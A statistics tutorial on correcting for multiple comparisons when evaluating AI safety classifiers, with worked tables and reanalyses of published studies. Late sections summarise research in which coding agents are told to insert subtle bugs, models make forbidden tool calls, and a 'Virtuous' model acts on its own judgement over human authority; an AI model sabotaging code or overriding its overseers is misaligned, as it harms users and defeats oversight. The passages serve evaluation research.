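Suppose an evaluator runs 20 independent tests at the 0.05 level and the null hypothesis is true in all of them. Each test has a 95% chance of avoiding a false positive, so the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. With ten tests, the chance is about 40%.

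### Two error rates and four procedures

A family of tests is the set over which an evaluator controls errors together. The next section covers how to choose it, and here it consists of Classifier A's comparisons with ten rivals. If R is the number of findings an evaluator declares and V is the number of those that are false, there are two error rates to control:

- The family-wise error rate is the probability that V is at least 1.
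- The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of V/R, counted as zero when R is zero.

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, argued that controlling the family-wise error rate is often stricter than researchers need. If a trial compares two treatments on many outcomes, one false finding among a dozen needn't overturn the conclusion that the new treatment is better. They showed that the false discovery rate equals the family-wise rate when every null hypothesis is true, and is never higher otherwise.

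Four standard procedures control one of the two rates. Each starts from m p-values, sorted from smallest to largest as p(1) to p(m), and a target rate of 5%.

- **Bonferroni** controls the family-wise error rate. The evaluator declares a finding wherever p is at most 0.05/m.
- **Holm** also controls the family-wise error rate. The evaluator compares p(1) with 0.05/m, p(2) with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The findings are the p-values before that point.
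- **Benjamini–Hochberg** controls the FDR if the tests are independent or positively dependent (a condition explained below). The evaluator finds the largest k for which p(k) is at most 0.05 × k/m and declares p(1) to p(k) findings.
- **Benjamini–Yekutieli** controls the FDR however the tests are related. It is the same rule with 0.05 divided by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m.

The Bonferroni correction works under any dependence between the tests because the chance of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is at most m × 0.05/m = 0.05 for m tests. Holm's procedure has the same guarantee and rejects every hypothesis that Bonferroni rejects, and sometimes more, so Bonferroni's only advantage is simplicity.

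The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure picks the p-value cut-off that gives the most findings while keeping the estimated share of false ones at 5% or less. Its inventors also describe it this way. If an evaluator runs m tests and counts every p-value up to a cut-off t as a finding, at most about m × t of the findings should be false positives. Dividing m × t by the number of findings gives the estimated share that are false.

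The two error rates differ if, for example, Classifier A is far better than five rivals and exactly as good as five others. If the tests were independent and their p-values could take any value between 0 and 1, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would produce at least one false finding in about 14% of studies, and Holm's procedure would do so in 4.9%. But the average share of false findings under Benjamini–Hochberg would be only 2.5%, because the findings would nearly always include the five real differences.

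*Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) calls Benjamini–Hochberg the most popular FDR method by far. The paper that introduced the method applied it to 15 comparisons from a trial of two heart-attack treatments. Three findings were significant under Bonferroni, none about deaths. Benjamini–Hochberg added a fourth, a reduction in deaths with a p-value of 0.0095. It's debatable whether a claim that important should rest on Benjamini–Hochberg's weaker guarantee.

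### Classifier A against ten rivals

Suppose we compare Classifier A with B, C and eight other invented classifiers on the 120 harmful prompts. The split column gives the number of prompts that only A flags, followed by the number that only the other classifier flags. The p-values come from the exact McNemar test, and the Bonferroni threshold is 0.005 in every row.

| Rival | Split | Rival's recall | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | Benjamini–Yekutieli threshold |
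|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 13–1 | 96/120 | 0.0018 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
| E | 11–1 | 98/120 | 0.0063 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
| F | 16–4 | 96/120 | 0.0118 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | 0.0051 |
| G | 17–5 | 96/120 | 0.0169 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
| B | 14–4 | 98/120 | 0.031 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | 0.0085 |
| H | 15–5 | 98/120 | 0.041 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |
| J | 9–3 | 102/120 | 0.146 | 0.0125 | 0.035 | 0.0119 |
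| K | 10–5 | 103/120 | 0.302 | 0.0167 | 0.040 | 0.0137 |
| C | 6–4 | 106/120 | 0.754 | 0.0250 | 0.045 | 0.0154 |
| L | 5–4 | 107/120 | 1 | 0.0500 | 0.050 | 0.0171 |

Without correction, A is significantly better than six rivals. Holm and Bonferroni keep only the comparison with D. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps the comparisons with D, E, F and G, because G's p-value is the largest that falls below its own threshold. Benjamini–Yekutieli keeps none, though D narrowly misses the threshold.

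Holm starts with the smallest p-value and stops at the first one that misses its threshold, while Benjamini–Hochberg finds the largest p-value that meets its threshold and keeps that result and all those with smaller p-values. If E's p-value had been 0.011, just above its threshold of 0.010, Benjamini–Hochberg would still have kept it because G, which has a larger p-value, passes.

An adjusted p-value is the smallest target level at which a procedure would still keep the finding. Readers can compare it directly with 0.05, or with a target of their own. For the i-th smallest p-value, the formulas are:

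- Bonferroni: m × p(i)
- Holm: (m − i + 1) × p(i), raised if necessary to match the value for the row above
- Benjamini–Hochberg: m × p(i)/i, lowered if necessary to match the value for the row below
- Benjamini–Yekutieli: the Benjamini–Hochberg value times 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is 2.93 for ten tests

Any value above 1 becomes 1.

| Rival | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg | Benjamini–Yekutieli |
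|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.054 |
| E | 0.063 | 0.057 | 0.032 | 0.093 |
| F | 0.118 | 0.095 | 0.039 | 0.115 |
| G | 0.169 | 0.118 | 0.042 | 0.124 |
| B | 0.309 | 0.185 | 0.062 | 0.181 |
| H | 0.414 | 0.207 | 0.069 | 0.202 |

The adjusted p-values for J, K, C and L are above 0.2 under every procedure.

E, B and H each flag 98 of the 120 prompts, ten fewer than A, but the unadjusted p-values for their comparisons with A are 0.0063, 0.031 and 0.041. The p-values differ because A disagrees with E on 12 prompts, with B on 18 and with H on 20, and a net lead of ten is less likely to arise by chance when there are fewer disagreements. After Benjamini–Hochberg correction, only the difference between A and E remains significant of these three differences. All three have the same measured recall, so this result is no evidence that E is the weakest.

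The 5% FDR target limits the average share of false findings over many studies. In any one study with four findings, the share can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. The target also doesn't mean that each of the four findings has a 5% chance of being false.

Which error rate to control depends on the decision. In *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency*, Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001) advise controlling the family-wise error rate when researchers will recommend one treatment based on the current experiment alone. A developer who will install a single classifier is in a similar position. Controlling the false discovery rate is better suited to screening, where an evaluator wants a shortlist of differences to check on new prompts.

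### When the tests are related

Ten comparisons that share Classifier A and the same prompts are not independent. Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controls the false discovery rate under a form of positive dependence called PRDS. *False Discovery Rate and Localizing Power* (2024) explains that, under this condition, learning that a true null hypothesis has a small p-value must not make small p-values in the other tests less likely. Formally, let X be the list of test statistics, and let D be any set of such lists where increasing any values of a list in D gives another list in D. For each true null hypothesis i, the probability that X lies in D, given that Xᵢ = x, must never fall as x rises.

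Benjamini and Yekutieli show that one-sided comparisons of several treatments with a single control group meet this condition when the data are normal. If the control group happens to do badly, every treatment looks better, so the errors go in the same direction.

Classifier A serves as the control group here, but the classifiers also share their prompts, which could change the correlations. Sharing prompts causes no problem for one-sided tests when the labels are yes-or-no. Each rival can only match A or do worse on a prompt that A flags, and can only match A or do better on one that A misses, so A's differences from two rivals never have opposite signs on the same prompt. If A and one rival have equal true recall, the correlation between that comparison and any other therefore can't be negative. This satisfies the condition when the test statistics are normal, so one-sided tests on a large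 benchmark should come close to meeting it.

The two-sided tests in the table may not meet this condition. Suppose A is truly better than D and exactly as good as J. A sample of prompts that happens to suit A can produce a small p-value for J by making A look better than J, and it also lowers D's p-value. A sample that happens to suit A badly can also produce a small p-value for J, by making A look worse than J, but it raises D's p-value. *On Controlling the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing* (2023) explains that the usual ways of checking the condition fail for this reason, and *Anchored multiple testing* (2026) notes that non-negative correlations alone don't guarantee the condition for two-sided tests.

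When every classifier is compared with every other, some comparisons tend to err in opposite directions. For example, a sample that happens to favor B increases B's measured lead over C but reduces A's measured lead over B. Benjamini and Yekutieli say that all-pairs comparisons of normal means don't meet their positive dependence condition. They leave open whether the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate for these comparisons, though earlier simulations had suggested that it does.

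*The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) gives a counterexample for correlated two-sided normal tests. In it, 96% of the null hypotheses are true, and one shared random factor pushes their test statistics and those of the real effects in opposite directions. With a target of 1% and enough tests, the FDR is above 1.04%. GPT-5.6 Pro produced the proof in about 90 minutes, and Dobriban checked it. Statisticians had long believed, based on simulations, that the procedure controlled the FDR for such tests whatever the correlations. An excess of 0.04 percentage points is easy to miss in a simulation, which may be why the belief lasted so long.

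The excess can be larger. Lei (2026), in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, constructed families of tests in which the FDR comes arbitrarily close to these values or exceeds them:

| Target FDR | Two-sided tests | One-sided tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 6.3% | 8.1% |
| 10% | 12.1% | 15.2% |

These are lower bounds on the worst case, and Lei reaches them with very large families of tests whose effects and correlations are chosen to raise the FDR. The one-sided examples require negative correlations between true null hypotheses and real effects. By the argument above, comparisons with a shared classifier don't have such correlations. Lei also proved that the ratio of the worst-case FDR to its target grows without limit as the target approaches zero, so very strict targets call for more caution.

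For ten tests related in any way, Benjamini and Yekutieli's theorem limits the FDR of the ordinary procedure to 5% × 2.93 = 14.6%. The corresponding limit can be reached when all the null hypotheses are true, but they describe the dependence required as bizarre and rare in practice. The positive-dependence condition is also stricter than necessary. *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure* (2026) points out that the procedure appears to work for many important distributions that don't meet this condition, and gives a much weaker sufficient condition.

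The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction removes the doubt about FDR control under dependence, but *Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence* (2020) describes it as much more conservative and says that methods that guard against the worst case generally lose power. In the example, it keeps none of the four findings. For two-sided comparisons with one shared classifier, the ordinary procedure is a reasonable default, provided the evaluator describes its FDR control as approximate. An evaluator who needs a firm guarantee can use Holm's procedure, which kept one finding here.

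Dependence between tests makes Bonferroni and Holm stricter than they need to be. If all ten rivals were copies of the same classifier, the ten tests would be one test, and dividing 0.05 by ten would be pointless. Arawjo warns against Bonferroni for this reason when comparisons share items. *Multiple McNemar Tests* (Westfall, Troendle and Pennello, 2010) presents a bootstrap method that accounts for the correlation.

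### Exact tests under correction

An exact McNemar test can give a p-value below 0.05 with six discordant pairs, but it needs at least nine to give one below 0.005, the Bonferroni threshold for ten tests. With eight, even an 8–0 split gives p = 0.0078.

The evidence needed for a significant difference increases with the number of tests. After Epstein applied Holm's correction to 378 pairs of language models, no two of the five highest scorers among the models tested through the same interface differed significantly, although their accuracy ranged from 82.2% to 92.7%. At that level of correction, a pair needs at least 14 discordant questions, which only one of the two models answers correctly, and with exactly 14 the same model must be right on all of them. A lead of 10.5 points on about 136 questions is a net lead of about 14 questions, so the difference would not be significant if the lower-scoring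 model alone were right on a few questions.

P-values from resampling have a similar limit, since 1,000 resamples can't resolve p-values more finely than 0.001. *Effect of EDTA, NaOCl, and HEDP-based irrigants on the mechanical properties*, a study of dental instruments, accounts for this when applying Holm's procedure to 360 tests. The strictest threshold is 0.05/360, which requires at least 7,200 resamples.

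Exact tests also have gaps between their possible p-values. With 12 discordant pairs, a 12–0 split gives a p-value of 0.0005 and an 11–1 split gives 0.0063, so a test with a threshold of 0.005 has a false-positive rate of 0.05%, a tenth of what the threshold allows. With the discordant totals in the example held fixed, the false-positive rates of the ten tests at that threshold add up to 2.0%, less than half of the 5% that Bonferroni allows.

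The gaps also matter without correction. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that the exact test's false-positive rate at the 0.05 level was barely above 3%, even with 100 matched pairs. If A were exactly as good as all ten rivals and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one uncorrected false positive with these discordant totals would be 28% rather than 40%.

Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps the FDR at or below its target when the tests are independent and discrete. Discreteness reduces the procedure's power, but several methods recover some of the lost power.

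The mid-p-values are 0.0010 for D, 0.0034 for E, 0.0072 for F, 0.0106 for G, 0.019 for B and 0.027 for H. With these values, Benjamini–Hochberg keeps all six findings and Holm keeps two.

**Tarone's screening** excludes tests that could not reach significance whatever the split. Suppose A meets the same ten rivals in one small category, with 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 discordant pairs. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.005, which none of these tests can reach. Tarone's method looks for the smallest whole number K such that at most K tests can reach 0.05/K:

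1. With K = 1 the threshold is 0.05. Two tests can reach it, those with 7 and 6 discordant pairs, which is too many.
2. With K = 2 the threshold is 0.025. Only the test with 7 pairs can reach it, so K is 2.

A 7–0 split, with a p-value of 0.016, would now be significant. The screening is fair because it uses only the number of discordant pairs, which doesn't show which classifier was right on each. But a stricter overall target can give a more lenient threshold. With a target of 3% instead of 5%, K would be 1 and the threshold would be 0.03. The method also doesn't help in the main example, where all ten tests can reach 0.005.

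**Methods based on the full distributions** go further by using every p-value that each test could have produced. Westfall and colleagues developed one for McNemar tests that controls the family-wise error rate. A simple version adds up, for each observed p-value, the probabilities that the ten tests would produce a p-value at least that small. For E this sum is 0.032, compared with a Bonferroni-adjusted p-value of 0.063, so E counts as a finding along with D. After D and E are set aside as in Holm's procedure, the sum for F is 0.055, just above the 0.05 threshold.

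The same sums can replace m × t in the Benjamini–Hochberg estimate of the share of false findings. At B's p-value of 0.031, the expected number of false positives is 0.13 instead of 0.31. Dividing by five findings gives an estimate of 2.6%, so B becomes a finding. At H's p-value the estimate is 5.3%, which is slightly too high for H to become one.

| Method | Findings with family-wise rate at 5% | Findings with FDR at 5% |
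|---|---|---|
| Exact p-values | 1 (Holm) | 4 (Benjamini–Hochberg) |
| Mid-p-values | 2 (Holm) | 6 (Benjamini–Hochberg) |
| Full distributions | 2 | 5 |

There is no general proof that this simple discrete rule controls the false discovery rate (FDR). *Dynamic adaptive procedures that control the false discovery rate* (2017) observes that, of the many methods developed for discrete tests, few had been shown to be both powerful and valid in finite samples. Durand, Junge and colleagues (2019), in *DiscreteFDR*, describe a software package that includes methods proven to control the FDR. But the proofs assume independent tests, so they don't strictly cover comparisons that share prompts.

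For a benchmark of this size, discrete methods with proven control are a better way to recover power than mid-p-values, which don't guarantee the error rate of each individual test. The number of findings ranges from one to six across these methods, so the evaluator has to choose a method before seeing the splits.

With larger data sets and clear differences, the choice between Benjamini–Hochberg and Bonferroni hardly matters. *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models* applied Benjamini–Hochberg to 25 McNemar tests on data sets of 655 to 7,663 items. Its p-values were generally 0.001 or less, which is also below Bonferroni's threshold of 0.002 for 25 tests.

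### Intervals for the findings an evaluator selects

Papers often give confidence intervals only for significant differences. An ordinary 95% interval contains the true value in 95% of all samples, but not in 95% of those where the result was significant. If two classifiers were equally good, and an evaluator reported the interval for their difference only when it excluded zero, every reported interval would miss the true difference.

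One solution is to widen the intervals based on how many comparisons the evaluator selects. If the evaluator selects R of m comparisons, each interval gets a confidence level of 1 − 0.05 × R/m. Benjamini–Hochberg selected four of ten here, so the level is 1 − 0.05 × 4/10 = 98%, and 2.33 replaces 1.96 in the Bonett–Price formula. For independent estimates, the false coverage rate, which is the expected share of reported intervals that miss their true value, is then at most 5%.

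A stricter option is to compute all ten intervals at a level of 1 − 0.05/10 = 99.5%, using 2.81 in the formula. If each interval achieves that level, all ten contain their true values in at least 95% of studies, regardless of which intervals the evaluator reports.

| Rival | Ordinary 95% interval for A's lead | 98%, adjusted for selecting four of ten | 99.5%, simultaneous for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
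| D | 3.7 to 16.0 points | 2.5 to 17.2 | 1.0 to 18.7 |
| E | 2.4 to 14.0 | 1.3 to 15.1 | −0.2 to 16.5 |
| F | 2.5 to 17.2 | 1.1 to 18.5 | −0.7 to 20.3 |
| G | 2.2 to 17.5 | 0.7 to 18.9 | −1.2 to 20.8 |

The 98% intervals all exclude zero, which agrees with the four Benjamini–Hochberg findings. Of the 99.5% intervals, only D's excludes zero, which agrees with Bonferroni. The intervals and tests can disagree in other cases because the Bonett–Price interval is approximate and the McNemar test is exact. Arawjo's software automatically widens its pairwise intervals for simultaneous coverage.

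Widening an interval doesn't change the estimate at its centre. A's true leads over these four rivals are probably somewhat smaller than the observed 8 to 10 points, because selecting results favours lucky ones, just as choosing a threshold on the test items does.

Corrected tests can also produce an interval for a classifier's rank. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) tests each pair of models in both directions and applies Holm's correction. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models that are significantly better, and its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse. Classifier A has the highest recall of the 11 classifiers, but only D is significantly worse after Holm's correction, so A's true rank could be anywhere from first to tenth.

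Rank intervals depend on the underlying tests being valid. Neuhof and Benjamini compared 15 models on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark with 57 subjects. They could clearly distinguish the models when they treated every answer as a separate observation. But when they treated the subjects as a sample from a wider range of subjects, the intervals overlapped, and three models could each have ranked fourth.

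## Which tests to correct together, and how correction changes conclusions

Classifier A's lead over Classifier B has a p-value of 0.031, which on its own is significant at the 0.05 level. Corrected as one of ten comparisons, the lead is not significant under either Holm's procedure or Benjamini–Hochberg. Both conclusions can be right, because the first applies to a claim about this comparison alone and the second to a claim drawn from all ten.

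### How the claim sets the family

Suppose the developer already uses B, and the evaluator writes down before the study that its purpose is to decide whether A should replace B. Only one test can then lead to a mistaken claim that A should replace B, and the chance of that is at most 5%, however many other classifiers the evaluator tests. The p-value of 0.031 therefore needs no correction. The other nine comparisons form a separate family, in which D, E, F and G remain significant after Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

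An evaluator has to name the main comparison before seeing the results. Otherwise, they can pick any rival with a small p-value, and any of the ten comparisons could have produced one.

| Claim | Correction needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A is better than B (the one planned comparison) | None | Supported, p = 0.031 |
| A is better than at least one of the ten rivals | Family-wise, over ten tests | Supported, adjusted p = 0.018 |
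| A is better than certain rivals, which the evaluator picks by their results | Holm or Benjamini–Hochberg, over ten tests | D with Holm; D, E, F and G with Benjamini–Hochberg |
| A is better than all ten rivals | None | Not supported, because J, K, C and L have p-values above 0.05 |

A claim needs correction if its parts are joined by "or", because any one of them could be significant by chance, but not if they are joined by "and", because all of them must be significant. For example, "A has higher recall than B or a lower false-positive rate" involves two tests, so the Bonferroni threshold for each is 0.025, and a p-value of 0.031 is too high. "A has higher recall than B and a lower false-positive rate" requires a p-value of 0.05 or less on both tests.

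Li and colleagues, who tested AI agents in simulated office services, applied Holm's procedure separately to each research question. To rank six models, they compared 15 pairs on three measures, which made 45 tests and a first threshold of 0.0011. No difference was significant after correction, since the smallest p-value was 0.006, for Claude Opus 4.6's lead of 24 percentage points over Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in task success.

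The result would have been different if Li and colleagues had planned only to test whether Flash-Lite completes fewer tasks than each of the other five models. The first two Holm thresholds would have been 0.01 and 0.0125, and the two smallest p-values (0.006 and 0.007) would have fallen below them. They write that Flash-Lite clearly trails, which is probably true but isn't statistically significant under the family of tests they chose.

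### When every category has to pass

Suppose a developer will install a classifier only if tests at the 5% level show that its recall is above 85% in every one of six harm categories, each with 20 prompts. The null hypothesis is that recall is 85% or lower in at least one category. If recall is that low for cybercrime, for example, the classifier can pass overall only by passing the cybercrime test, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. The other five tests can only make passing harder. Statisticians call this an intersection–union test, and it needs no correction.

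With 20 prompts per category, a classifier has to flag all 20 to show recall above 85% at the 5% level. A classifier with a recall of exactly 85% does so 3.9% of the time. If its recall were 85% in all six categories, it would pass at least one of the six tests in 21% of studies, so a claim that recall exceeds 85% in at least one category needs correction. A claim about every category doesn't, because the classifier has to pass all six tests. A Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold for each test to 0.0083, which no classifier could meet because even 20/20 gives a p-value of 0.039.

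The price is power:

| True recall in every category | Prompts per category | Chance of passing one category | Chance of passing all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20 | 36% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 20 | 82% | 30% |
| 95% | 120 | 98% | 90% |

The last row requires 720 harmful prompts. Even if the rule applied only to the two most dangerous categories, with 20 prompts in each, a classifier with 95% recall would still pass only 13% of the time.

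### Screening for regressions

Correction protects against false findings, which is what a customer wants when a developer announces that a new filter is better. When the developer is checking whether an update broke something, missing a real drop in performance is the worse mistake, and correction makes it more likely.

Suppose the old version of a classifier flags all 20 prompts in one category, and the updated version misses each of them with 20% probability. The evaluator compares the two versions with a one-sided exact McNemar test in each of six categories. In this category, the versions can disagree only on prompts the new one misses, so k misses give a p-value of 1/2^k.

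| Significance level in each category | Losses needed | Chance of catching the drop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0083 (Bonferroni for six tests) | 7 | 9% |
| 0.05 | 5 | 37% |
| 0.125 | 3 | 79% |

With the Bonferroni correction, the tests would miss a drop of 20 percentage points in recall more than nine times out of ten. The loosest significance level catches most such drops but raises more false alarms, averaging up to 0.75 per update when nothing has changed.

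The evaluator can deal with those by retesting each flagged category on 60 new prompts at the 0.05 level, which confirms a drop of this size more than 99% of the time. The probability that an unchanged category fails both stages is at most 0.125 × 0.05, or about 0.6%. Over six categories the total is less than 4%, so the confirmed regressions meet the usual family-wise standard. The retest needs new prompts because the evaluator selected the category for doing badly on the old ones.

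### The case against routine correction

Some researchers reject routine correction altogether. In *No Adjustments Are Needed for Multiple Comparisons*, the epidemiologist Rothman (1990) argued that correction starts from the implausible assumption that chance explains everything in the data until proven otherwise. If most of the effects under study are real, correction mainly hides them. He also thought researchers should be willing to follow leads that may turn out to be wrong.

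The argument partly holds for classifiers. The null hypothesis of exactly equal recall is rarely true, because two systems with different designs almost certainly differ in true recall, if only by a fraction of a point. But an evaluator can still get the direction of the difference wrong or report a trivial difference as a large one, and picking the best of many results makes both errors more likely. A company comparing its own product with ten competitors also has more reason to exaggerate than the researcher Rothman describes.

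Greenland and Robins (1991) replied to Rothman in *Empirical-Bayes Adjustments for Multiple Comparisons Are Sometimes Useful*. They agreed with him when the aim is only to report and interpret data, provided researchers give up the usual frequentist interpretation of their results. But they argued that Bayesian-style adjustments can give a better basis when someone must make a set of decisions from the data. Choosing a safety classifier is a decision of this kind.

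*Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2012) proposes using a hierarchical model instead of a correction such as Bonferroni. Bonferroni leaves each estimate unchanged and widens its interval. A hierarchical model treats the categories as draws from a common distribution and moves their estimates towards each other, so extreme results become less extreme before anyone compares them.

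For example, suppose Classifier A flags 20, 19, 19, 18, 17 and 15 of the 20 prompts in six categories, or 108 of 120 in all. The scores have a variance of 0.0080. Sampling error accounts for about 0.0043 of it, and the remaining 0.0037 is the estimated variance of the true recalls. Each category's estimate then becomes

overall recall + w × (category's recall − overall recall), with w = 0.0037/0.0080 = 0.46

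The lowest category's estimate rises from 75% to 83%, and the highest falls from 100% to 95%. The gap between them shrinks from 25 points to less than 12. The lowest category's interval also narrows, from 53–89% with the Wilson method to about 71–93%, although a full model would widen the second interval somewhat to account for the uncertainty in w.

This adjustment can do harm when a category has to meet a safety requirement. If the category at 15/20 covers chemical weapons and the requirement is 80%, the raw score of 75% fails, but the adjusted estimate passes because the classifier did well on other kinds of harm. The model also assumes that the evaluator had no reason to expect any particular category to be harder, and with only six categories the estimate of w is rough. Hierarchical estimates work well for describing a classifier's performance across categories or choosing which category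 to study next, but a claim that one category meets a requirement should be based on the results for that category's own prompts.

Critics also object that the family is arbitrary, since nobody corrects for every test they will run in their career. Choosing the family according to the claim being made answers most of this objection.

### Choices that readers don't see

Corrections count the tests that an evaluator reports. Many other results may have been available.

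For example, leaving out the six contested prompts labelled "harmful" lowers the p-value from 0.075 to 0.008 in the test of whether Classifier A's recall is above 85%. Either analysis might be defensible, but if an evaluator tries both and reports only the second, the result is significant because of which analysis they chose.

Three treatments of contested prompts, four metrics and five thresholds allow 60 analyses of the same data. Their results are so correlated that dividing 0.05 by 60 would be far too strict, but nobody can work out the right divisor afterwards. Choosing the analysis before running the classifier avoids the problem.

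The wording of the instructions given to a classifier is another such choice. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared ten safety classifiers on 1,445 prompts. He used a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0011 to correct for all 45 pairwise comparisons, and the differences he reports as significant all met it. He also ran five of the classifiers with seven different instruction templates. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy varied by only 1.0 point, but ShieldGemma-2B's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. With the other nine classifiers at their main scores, that range would place ShieldGemma-2B anywhere from fourth to eighth, and the Bonferroni correction does not account for this variation.

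**Repeated testing** as batches of labelled items arrive raises the chance of a false finding. Suppose two classifiers are equally good, and an evaluator reruns the exact McNemar test after every new discordant pair, stopping as soon as the p-value is below 0.05. By the 20th pair, the chance of a false finding is 10.7%, compared with 4.1% for a single test on all 20. With enough prompts, it would approach 100%. An evaluator who wants to test early can plan the tests in advance and divide the 0.05 error allowance among them, for example by running five tests at 0.01 each. The Pocock design, which comes from clinical trials, allows a threshold of about 0.016 for each of five equally spaced tests.

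**Reusing a test set** across versions of a classifier has a similar effect. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions on the same 120 harmful prompts, and each has a true recall of exactly 85%. If their errors were independent, there would be a better than even chance that at least one version would appear to exceed 85%. Similar versions make similar errors, which lowers that chance. But developers also read the prompts that a version missed and correct those errors, so scores can rise without any improvement on new prompts.

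Li and colleagues wrote general instructions for their agents after analysing 1,200 runs on the benchmark's own tasks. With those instructions and guides to each service, task success rose by 39 to 63 points for the six models in their common test environment, and the gains remained clearly significant after Holm's correction. They still call the gains an upper bound until someone checks them on tasks not used in the tuning.

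Young found that Qwen3Guard-8B correctly classified 91.0% of 1,300 prompts from public datasets but only 33.8% of 145 new ones. Part of the gap may come from training on public prompts, as Young suspects. But he wrote most of the new prompts to disguise harmful requests as ordinary professional ones, so they were probably harder anyway. A developer can set some prompts aside and use them only for a final test.

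### Published results before and after correction

Three recent papers give enough detail to compare the number of findings before and after correction. In the first, Cartagena and Teixeira measured how system prompts affect forbidden tool calls in six models.

In *ProactBench*, Harfi, Salimi and colleagues (2026) tested whether 16 chat models act on needs that a user has implied but not stated. They calculated all 36 correlations among nine scores, six from standard benchmarks and three from ProactBench. One of the ProactBench scores, Recovery, measures whether a model offers useful, specific advice after the user has signalled that the task is finished.

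*Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* (McAllister, Abdidizaji and colleagues, 2026) studies a chain of AI agents that write code together. In half the runs, the researchers instructed the agent that writes the program to insert subtle bugs. They tested ten models on 164 programming problems, using two styles of prompt, with or without a reviewer and a "fixer" at the end of the chain. For each model, a McNemar test compares the number of problems the chain solved only without sabotage with the number it solved only with sabotage.

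| Family of tests | Tests | Uncorrected findings | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartagena and Teixeira, pairs of system prompts | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Harfi and colleagues, all correlations | 36 | 33 | 26 | 33 |
| Of these, Recovery with standard benchmarks | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| McAllister and colleagues, original prompts, no fixer | 10 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| McAllister and colleagues, simplified prompts, with fixer | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

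Cartagena and Teixeira used Bonferroni, which kept 16 of their 18 findings. The two it dropped have p-values of 0.007 and 0.017, and both concern harm: telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 to use tools freely lowered their rates of avoiding forbidden calls by 5 or 6 points. Holm's last two thresholds are 0.025 and 0.05, so it keeps both findings with the same guarantee. (Neither correction allows for the repeated runs.)

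Correction helps Harfi and colleagues argue that Recovery measures something standard benchmarks don't, because they cite as evidence that none of its six correlations survives Holm's procedure. But with only 16 models, a correlation had to reach about 0.65 to pass the procedure's first step, so a fairly strong one could still fail. Recovery's average correlation with the standard benchmarks is 0.51, with an interval of 0.29 to 0.71, which indicates some correlation. Their better evidence is that the standard benchmarks correlate more strongly with each other, at 0.83 on average. The interval for the difference between the two averages, 0.08 to 0.57, excludes zero.

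McAllister and colleagues also conclude that the fixer neutralises the attack "in a statistical sense", because no test in that family is significant after correction. With simplified prompts and the fixer, sabotage broke six of Gemma 3 4B's programs and fixed none, which gives a p-value of 0.031 before correction and 0.31 after. The Bonett–Price interval for this 6–0 split runs from 0.3 to 6.9 points, so the remaining damage to that model could be considerable.

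The results are clearer when summed over the ten models. With simplified prompts and no fixer, sabotage broke 236 programs and fixed 7. With the fixer, it broke 27 and fixed 5, so the fixer removed about 90% of the net damage. Some damage probably remained, since a 27–5 split has an exact p-value of 0.0001, although that value is too small because the same problems recur across models. With the original prompts and a fixer, sabotage broke 50 programs and fixed 67, which shows no sign of harm.

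With the original prompts and no fixer, the finding that loses significance after Holm correction is odd, because Gemma 3 4B solved more problems when sabotaged (a 16–32 split, p = 0.021). McAllister and colleagues suggest that the small model lost track of the task in the long original prompts and that the detailed sabotage instructions refocused it. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, so some caution is reasonable.

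The significance of another finding in the same family depends on the choice of test. A 24–9 split for Qwen 3.5 4B has an approximate p-value of 0.009, just below its Holm threshold of 0.01, but an exact p-value of 0.0135, which is above the threshold.

### A HarmBench table without correction

Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, trained versions of a language model to follow different written principles. The "Virtuous" version pursues excellence and acts on its own judgement, while the "Subordinate" version defers to human authority. The researchers measured how often each version complied with harmful requests from HarmBench. They note that they did not correct their tests for multiple comparisons. For the versions built on Qwen3.5-35B, the published percentages and totals are enough to recover the counts to within one item in a denominator.

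| Category | Virtuous | Subordinate | Published p-value | Holm-adjusted | Benjamini–Hochberg-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 10/63 | 19/64 | 0.064 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Illegal activities | 3/65 | 8/65 | 0.115 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Chemical and biological | 0/39 | 3/40 | 0.241 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Other harms | 0/22 | 2/22 | 0.488 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Cybercrime | 13/66 | 11/64 | 0.712 | 1 | 0.85 |
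| Harassment | 0/25 | 0/25 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

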